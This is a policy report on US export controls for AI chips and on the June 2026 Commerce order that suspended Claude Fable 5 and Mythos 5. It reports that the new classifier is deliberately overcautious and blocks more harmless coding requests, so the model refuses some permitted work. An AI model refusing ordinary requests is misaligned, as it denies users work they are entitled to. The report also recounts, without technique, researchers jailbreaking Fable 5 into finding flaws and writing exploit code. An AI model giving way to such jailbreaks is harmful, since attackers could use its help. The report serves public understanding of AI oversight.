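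The standalone bill would have loosened the rules for everyone else. An American company that qualified as "trusted" could have sent chips without the usual licence to any country not on the list, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. It would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and submit to a yearly audit or attestation. A dependent state could have gained faster access to rented computing this way, but not to chips of its own.

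### How Congress dropped the Act

The Senate passed its defence bill with the GAIN AI Act in it on 9 October 2025, but the House version had no similar provision, according to Mondaq. An amendment with the same certificate had reached the House Rules Committee in September, and House members introduced a companion bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), at the end of October. Negotiators from the two chambers left the measure out of the final defence law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) notes that it had supporters in both parties. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with the White House's backing, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

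### Supply conditions in the H200 rule

A few weeks later, in January 2026, the government adopted part of the idea in its H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule contains several conditions about American supply. The Act has no separate ground for concerns about scarcity, and BIS justified the conditions on grounds of national security. It wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

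The exporter must certify that there is enough of the product in the United States, which means promising not to fill a licensed Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States beyond normal lead times. The condition covers US orders for any of the exporter's "advanced-node" products, so a Chinese company that orders one product can lose its place to an American company that orders a different one, even after the exporter has a licence.

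The exporter must also certify that production for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. This is hard to check because it depends on what a factory in Taiwan would have made without the Chinese order, and the exporter, which knows most about that, profits from the sale. BIS requires supporting data and promises to confirm the certificates routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

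Finally, the rule limits exports to China and Macau to half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The rule's introduction measures this in units of product, while the regulation itself uses total processing performance. The two measures are equivalent for a single model whose specifications have not changed. If American customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China. But the regulation counts American deliveries from the day the chip first went on sale, so the limit is generous for a model that has been selling for several years, and it does not tighten when American customers are waiting for chips.

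| | GAIN AI amendment | Standalone GAIN AI bill | H200 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes first | United States persons | United States persons | Customers in the United States, for use there |
| First refusal | Yes, with public terms | Yes, with commercial secrets protected | No |
| Unfilled home orders | Block the licence | Block the licence if documented and late | Block any delivery that would delay them |
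| Production capacity | No foreseeable reduction for Americans | No foreseeable reduction in critical capacity within 12 months | No use of foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users |
| Better prices for foreigners | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not addressed |
| Limit on volume | None | None | Half of American shipments |
| Status | Dropped from the 2026 defence law | Not enacted | In force since January 2026 |

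President Trump announced that the United States would receive 25 per cent of H200 sales to China, Roll Call reports, so the government stood to gain from exports that its own rule made conditional. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland, so there has been little to collect lately. Her report does not link the halt to the supply conditions, and it is therefore not evidence that those conditions have held back any sales.

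### The revival of the idea in 2026

On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a chip bill that Lawfare treats as a successor to GAIN AI. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April. The Senate version would require the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence for a country of concern, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it.

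The AI OVERWATCH Act would move the duty to certify from the seller to the government. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks in July 2026, the department would certify to Congress that exports of less advanced chips do not undermine American supply or draw away foundry capacity. The summary includes no right of first refusal. It also says the H200 rule adopted the "core principles" of GAIN AI, which is fair for the clauses on unfilled orders and capacity but not for first refusal or price. The Act would prohibit exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months on security grounds, regardless of American supply.

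By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act into the final defence package for 2027, Eastland reports, but Congress had not yet passed it. On 3 December, Huang had told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had fought GAIN AI a year earlier and that Huang had called it "detrimental". Huang said he did not recall saying so and did not know the bill's details.

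### Who gets what under each rule

How an export control divides scarce chips depends heavily on its wording. Suppose a seller makes 100 identical chips, and home buyers order 90, allies 30 and a rival 20, for a total of 140. With no export control and equal rationing, each group gets 100/140, or about 71 per cent, of its order.

| Rule | Home buyers (want 90) | Allies (want 30) | Rival (wants 20) |
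|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rationing | 64 | 21 | 14 |
| Home first against everyone | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Home first against the rival alone; equal rationing for the rest | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Home first against the rival alone; seller fills home orders before allies' | 90 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

If home buyers are served before everyone else, only 10 chips are left for other countries. Sharing those in proportion to orders gives allies 6, compared with 21 under equal rationing. If the rule applies only to the rival, allies do better than with no rule, because the rival's 14 chips return to the pool, and about 11 of them go to home buyers and nearly 4 to allies. Which countries the rule covers therefore matters more to an ally than any other clause in such a bill.

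In the third row, home buyers have 75 of the 90 chips they ordered, which leaves a backlog of 15. The seller can't certify that it has no backlog, so the department must refuse every licence for the rival, as it would if the backlog were a single chip. As long as the seller rations home buyers and allies equally, the home-first rule works as a complete ban on sales to the rival until output reaches 120. At an output of 130, the rival could buy 10 chips under the home-first rule but none under a security control.

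However, the seller does not have to treat home buyers and allies equally. It could fill all 90 home orders first, as in the last row, leaving 10 chips and no American backlog. It could truthfully certify this and apply for a licence to sell those 10 to the rival, even though allies were still waiting for 30. If the rival offered the highest price, the price clause would not block the sale, because it forbids only terms that are better for foreigners. Officials could still refuse the licence, but neither version of the GAIN AI Act put allies ahead of the rival, and the H200 rule does not either.

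Buyers can also change the result by ordering more than they need. If home buyers in the third row expected to get only five-sixths of their orders, they might order 108 chips in the hope of receiving 90. Orders from home and allies would then total 138, so home buyers would get about 78 chips and the recorded backlog would double from 15 to 30. Allies would get about three fewer chips because American buyers had overstated their demand. The standalone bill limited this by counting only documented requests, and it required the department to write rules for buyers who did not ask in good faith.

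### When withholding a chip frees nothing

So far, every buyer in the example has wanted the same chip from the same production line. Suppose instead that the 100 chips are a new model that only home buyers and allies can buy, and that the rival wants 20 chips of an older model from a separate line. Home buyers get 75 and allies get 25, whether or not the rival receives its chips. If the government forbids the export, the older line stands idle and the seller loses 20 sales, but the home backlog is still 15 and no American gets a chip sooner. There may still be a good security reason to deny the rival those chips.

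The texts treat this case differently. Under the September 2025 amendment, an unfilled American order for a "comparable" chip was enough to block the licence. If officials considered the new model comparable with the old, the amendment would have blocked the export without helping the American buyer. The standalone bill fixed this by counting comparable chips only if they used a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". The H200 rule reaches a similar result by making approval depend on whether the export would delay American orders or use capacity they would otherwise have had.

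Nvidia's real products fall between the two cases. TSMC makes both the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on versions of the same manufacturing process, but it makes the latest generation, Rubin, on a more advanced one. An H200 for China can therefore take silicon capacity from a Blackwell but hardly from a Rubin. The exchange is not one for one either. A Blackwell contains two large pieces of silicon where an H200 has one, and the Blackwell Ultra version has 288 gigabytes of fast memory compared with 141. The memory in 20 withheld H200s would be enough for

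20 × 141 / 288 ≈ 10

Blackwell Ultras. American buyers would gain about ten better chips for the twenty that China lost, provided that nothing else was short.

The exports may hurt American buyers most by using up memory, since memory accounted for most of the recent growth in Nvidia's supply commitments. Rubin uses a newer type of memory than the H200, but the same companies make both and can shift some production between them. The H200 rule's condition on foundry capacity doesn't cover memory, and its condition on delayed orders does so only if the exporter traces a late Rubin delivery to memory used in H200s. The standalone bill's reference to similar "supply" would have covered memory more directly.

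Timing also affects how much supply a control frees for American buyers. A control that BIS imposes without warning frees the least, because nobody can turn a finished chip into a different one. When the government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia still had stock and purchase commitments for this China-only chip. It expected to write off $5.5 billion, but the charge came to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. Most of what the government withheld from China was therefore of no use to American buyers. With a year's warning, Nvidia could have ordered different chips from the foundry and different memory.

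## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department has regularly used is-informed letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. On 12 June 2026, the department sent Anthropic one about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter applied worldwide, and customers lost access to models they were using that day.

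### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

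Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with it and block requests that could help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately made them overcautious, so that a user who got slightly past them would normally get only harmless answers. It still expected people to find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours looking for them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks.

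The government was also planning a regular procedure for such tests. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that developers could use it to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the order stated it created no mandatory licensing. Fable 5 came out before the framework was due.

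### From the letter to the return of access

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, a reprint of a Bloomberg report). Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties and kept the requirement in force until further notice.

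Under American export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter therefore covered an Anthropic engineer in California on a temporary work visa, but not a colleague with a green card. It did not forbid Americans to use the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

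Anthropic could have applied for licences through the department's ordinary online system, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. That was hardly practical for a product the company said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff met department officials on 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

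On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which relaxed the requirement only for Mythos 5. He had decided that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, 2026). The letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American and said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. For the next four days, selected users had access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while the public version, Fable 5, remained unavailable.

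Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, ending the order after 18 days. He explained that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

| Users | Model | When access returned | Basis or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed American organisations and their foreign staff | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | Approval by the US government |
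| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | Exemption in Lutnick's second letter |
| The public worldwide, on Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 | 1 July | A stricter classifier |
| Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | Fable 5 | After 30 June; Anthropic promised speed but gave no date | The same classifier |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | After 30 June; no date given | Coordination between Anthropic and the government |

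The foreign Glasswing partners waited longest for access among the organisations Anthropic had chosen to trust. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access had weakened allies' cyber defences. On 30 June, Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over which further partners would get the model. The next day, the company announced that access to both models was back, without saying which partners that included.

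Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained with the government's help. The classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes Fable 5 slightly less useful than before.

Anthropic also committed to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing capacity for joint research. Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of earlier cooperation rather than a condition for ending the order. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests.

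According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic amended its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users, it could comply with another such order by cutting off only them. American customers, who lost Fable 5 along with everyone else in June, would then have less reason to press for restoring access.

### What set off the order

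Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic has given the fullest account on the record. It says the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

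Officials have confirmed very little of this. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

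Only press accounts describe how the report got from Amazon to the cabinet. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, repeats reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that, but insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic mentioned no such deadline in its own statements, only that the order took effect immediately.

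The two sides also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's version, saying that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too.

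Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in its first statement. It did so on 30 June, and added that every model it tested could produce the same code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is right, removing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic is also the only source for the claim that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. In late July, Rasser wrote that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had validated them.

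Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, which is hard to explain as a punishment of Anthropic. That was only a request, though, while the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

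### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, concerns foreign military intelligence services.

The military-intelligence provision is much narrower than the order. It covers a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick also required a licence for a user in Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown finds some basis for fearing such uses in what is publicly known about the models' offensive abilities, but no precedent for applying the provision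 to every foreign person regardless of country or use. The department could argue that a Russian agency might use an account opened anywhere, but it did not do so in the letter.

Section 4817 has no list of countries, but it applies only to "technology", which the Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. Lutnick did not say what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

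### Is using a model an export?

The letter restricts the bank in Warsaw only if something in the bank's exchange with Fable 5 counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best, but the bank never receives them. A control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, and Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

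The answers do leave the country. Export law could cover an answer if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would be a reason to block dangerous answers, but most answers contain no such information. If the bank asks for a summary of a loan contract, for example, the reply would contain nothing about a controlled item. Harvard Law Review also notes that Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

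The remaining theory is that access to the model itself counts as an export. Only this theory explains an order against every foreign user, but it conflicts with BIS's earlier advisory opinions on the remote use of software. The deemed export rule also requires a "release" of technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 see neither its weights nor its code, and BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release.

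The department's best reply may be that access allows distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. A rival who collects enough answers can reproduce some of the original's abilities, so access gradually transfers part of what the weights contain. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes recover an ordinary program's source code from its machine-readable object code, yet the regulations exempt object code from the deemed-export rule. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it could justify limits on customers who send millions, but hardly a ban on someone who sends ten a day.

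Congress has not settled the question. According to Rozenshtein, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS had supported, in January 2026, but WilmerHale noted in November that it had not become law. The House vote does not prove that BIS lacked this power, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. A court would decide the matter on the text of the 2018 Act.

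The Treasury's sanctions power would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. But that law bars the President from controlling "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, raised these questions in a lawsuit it filed against the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to annul the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was eroding its viability as a business.

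Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any new agency power of great economic or political importance. Rasser writes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs.

Legion dropped its case once access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no decision on whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export. Anthropic never sued over the order. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk and conceded nothing about the law, so the department can make the same claim again. The next customer to challenge it may not get a ruling either, since an order that lasts 18 days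 can end before a judge rules.

### Foreign access to new models since June

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it was restricting a release at the government's request. Mayer Brown does not name the developer, but DW reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The developer said it had given the government the names of the companies taking part, and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the following weeks. No one has reported a licence requirement for GPT-5.6. A foreign customer who had to wait for the model had even less to challenge in court than Legion did, because the developer had agreed to the delay.

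Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. Until then, he pointed developers to the voluntary framework in the June executive order. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". So a developer that declines to take part risks a letter like Anthropic's. Taking part may not remove that risk, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and received its letter three days afterwards.

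The government can also issue an is-informed letter quickly. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that such a letter does not need their formal approval. No interagency review took place before the June order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

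Several proposals aim for a more predictable process. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary classification in the export regulations, so that every developer would know which technical thresholds concern the government. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency that could check an urgent claim about a model within 72 hours and would have to give written findings within 30 days. Under this proposal, a narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and closer monitoring, while an acute threat could justify an emergency order. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

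BIS took neither route in its remote-access rule of November 2026, which set no general licence requirement for foreigners who use American models. One provision affects models indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is required when rented computing above a set amount is used to train or supply models for companies from China and other embargoed countries. That amount is a combined processing score of 12 million, which 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold would reach.

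The November rule also rests on a different legal theory from the June letter. According to WilmerHale, BIS treats a data centre's switch to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country of the chips, which are physical goods and plainly come under export law. BIS therefore did not have to claim that a customer who uses a model receives an export. Under the new rule, the bank in Warsaw can use Fable 5 without a licence, unless the department sends Anthropic another letter.

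## Home buyers first, denial to rivals, or wide sale

Congress and the chip industry have argued over chips for much longer than over access to models. Some Americans want chipmakers to serve domestic buyers before Chinese ones. Others would refuse Chinese buyers the best chips even if no American buyer were waiting. Nvidia and its supporters want to sell nearly everywhere, within the government's national security limits. All three groups say they want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about the effects of selling or refusing to sell.

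### The case for serving Americans first

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the GAIN AI Act, argued for putting home buyers first. He compared advanced chips to a jet engine for the American AI industry and said that, because supply was limited worldwide, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. can't use" for research and growth (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*).

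The argument for serving home buyers first holds only if factories can't make more chips soon and Americans are ready to use the ones China doesn't get. It doesn't depend on how dangerous the Chinese buyer is, so Senators Banks and Warren could apply their bill to chips that the government was otherwise willing to let China have. The argument is strongest for buyers such as universities. Their research benefits many people who pay Nvidia nothing, so the country would gain more from a chip than the price a university can offer for it.

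Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, calls the bill protectionism in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He objects that it would ration even weaker chips such as the H20, which in his view pose no threat to national security. Supporters can accept much of this, since Carson wanted the Act partly to help American competitiveness. They can also answer that making a harmless chip may use up memory or factory time that would have gone into a better chip for an American buyer. This is true only of some chips, as the example of the older production line showed.

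Howell also expects the paperwork to slow deliveries to everyone. He quotes David Sacks, then an adviser to the Trump administration, who called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei", Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Brookings adds that a foreign buyer has less reason to negotiate a deal if an American buyer can take it over at the last moment. Foreign chipmakers could also use the public notice of each sale when bargaining. The standalone bill's protection of commercial secrets addressed only part of this problem.

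Brookings is more persuasive on the duty to foresee a backlog. A factory in Taiwan can fall behind without its American customer ever learning why, and a year later officials may decide that the delay was foreseeable. An honest seller might therefore give up a permitted sale rather than risk a false certificate. Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but both buy many chips and would have had priority under the bill, so their donations do not obviously explain its opposition.

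### Are American buyers really waiting?

The home-first argument fails if Americans can already get the chips they want, and Howell maintains that they can. He quotes Nvidia's assurance that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world. He also quotes Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings cites cloud companies' accounts from October 2025. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company had been short of space or power rather than processors. Amazon's Andy Jassy thought power might be the bottleneck and chips might become the bottleneck later.

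A year later, Nvidia's Kress said that the November 2026 remote-access rule would not reduce the company's revenue at all because of the backlog of demand for advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. If both are roughly right, other customers will buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips that would have gone to data centres serving Chinese companies.

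Kratsios may have been right about 2025, but his remark is a poor guide to the present shortage. Kress's remark also has limits. She did not say how many of the waiting buyers were American, and a queue for Nvidia's newest chips doesn't mean that anyone in the United States wants an H200.

Some orders in the queue may be duplicates. In a shortage, a cloud company can order the same computing power from Nvidia and from a competitor, or through two server builders, and cancel whichever order would arrive later. The recorded backlog then overstates demand. Neither Carson nor the bill's critics count the duplicate orders. Nvidia's large purchase commitments suggest that it believes most of its customers. Data on deposits, cancellations and how soon delivered chips start running would be better evidence, because they show what buyers do rather than what the seller expects.

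Even a genuine order can be a poor reason to block an export. Under the home-first certificate, an American company's unfilled order could have counted against a sale to China even if the company lacked the electricity to run the chips.

### The case for refusing a rival in any market

Supporters of denial would keep the best chips from China even if every American buyer had enough. They believe that computing power largely decides who leads in AI, and that China's military would benefit from a Chinese lead. The harm they fear comes from what a Chinese laboratory or army would do with the chips, so it would remain after the shortage ended.

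Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that the AI race "is not simply about market share". He said that if advanced chips were going to China, that door "must be slammed shut". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, saying she had never met an American who thought the Chinese military should be allowed to use American AI against the United States.

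Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports denying chips to China because he expects the country to need many years to build its own chip industry, and thinks American chips would give it a large boost in the meantime. China will build that industry "one way or another", he wrote in January 2026, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His argument doesn't depend on his motives, though his company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from holding them back.

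The chips on offer to China are old, but developers were still doing much of the frontier's work on chips of that generation when the government decided to let China have them. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* reports a December 2025 count by the Institute for Progress, a research institute, of the world's most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI processors. Of the top 20, 18 mainly used chips from the H200's generation, called Hopper. The count is now a year old, and Nvidia's newest chips are two generations ahead of Hopper.

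By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from AMD, another American designer, for companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Pentagon has linked some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, to the Chinese military. None of the approved chips had shipped by May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

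Supporters of denial also don't trust the seller to judge the danger. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accused Nvidia of "a pattern of disregard for national security" that had endangered America's lead, in a statement quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang said he was not familiar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them. The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and chose its contents. But if Huang doesn't know how armies use his chips, his opinion that a sale is safe is a weak reason to allow it. The same distrust is a reason to doubt a home-first rule that relies on the seller to certify the facts about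 its own orders and factories.

### The case for selling widely

Huang gave Nvidia's position in full to House members on 1 December 2026, in a statement CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He wants the world's AI infrastructure to be built on American technology. He argued that countries that build on American chips create customers for American models and services, and that if those chips become the global standard, the US government can better shape who gets the most advanced technology. Refusing to sell, he said, gives companies such as Huawei "a protected home market" to grow in before they compete abroad. He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead.

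Huang accepted that national security must limit what American companies sell and to whom, but he wants them to compete within those limits. Sacks has similarly judged each proposed control by whether it helps American technology dominate the world market. He does not want much of the developing world to be running Chinese models on Huawei's hardware in five years.

Howell explains how a control might produce that outcome. Companies that cannot rely on American parts learn to make products without them, which trade lawyers call "designing out". Once a product contains no American technology, American export law may no longer apply to it, in which case the United States has lost both the customer and its power over that customer.

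He also worries about research. Lost exports leave less money for designing the next chip, and engineers who might have worked on it spend their time making weaker versions that fit under the export thresholds. Engineers do this extra work because the controls are partial, so either a complete ban on sales to China or free sale would end it.

The first cost looks small at present. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper products to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about two per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Its profit that quarter was $65.3 billion. Huang would answer that the controls made the sales so small. In 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion, but even all of that would have added only about 11 per cent to Nvidia's revenue, which is about $463 billion a year at the October quarter's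 rate. The market has probably grown since, but while chips are short Nvidia can serve it only by taking chips from other paying customers. Sales to China would do more for Nvidia's research once the shortage eases, but the home-first argument also loses its force then.

### Does a customer stay dependent?

Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that its share had fallen to zero (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*), and he blamed American policy. If American policy were the only cause, Chinese buyers should have returned when Washington allowed sales of the H200.

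Chinese companies wanted to buy Nvidia's chips again, but their government mostly stopped them. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each in 2026. Around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology even though Chinese companies need more computing power. This supports Amodei's view that the United States "cannot get the Chinese 'addicted'" to its chips.

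Huang can fairly reply that a buyer who had watched Washington reverse itself over the H20 in 2025 had good reason not to depend on the H200. Beijing may have decided on self-sufficiency partly because the United States was an unreliable supplier. But China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips, so the controls did not create its ambition to make its own chips. It is also hard to see how wide sale can deprive Huawei of a protected home market when Beijing is willing to protect it.

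Denial can also give China less new computing power than wide sale at first, but more later. Suppose that Chinese factories produce 100 units of computing power in the first year. If Nvidia sells China another 50 units every year, Chinese output grows by 20 per cent a year. If Nvidia sells nothing, Chinese output grows by 30 per cent a year because Chinese chipmakers gain those customers. The table uses these invented figures to show the new computing power China would get each year from both sources.

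| Year | Nvidia sells 50 units a year | Nvidia sells nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 194 | 169 |
| 5 | 257 | 286 |
| 7 | 349 | 483 |

Refusing the sale gives China less new computing power than selling would in each of the first four years, and more from the fifth year on. China's cumulative total is higher under refusal only from the seventh year. People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about the sale. Someone who expects the next four years to decide the AI race would refuse it, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades might make it.

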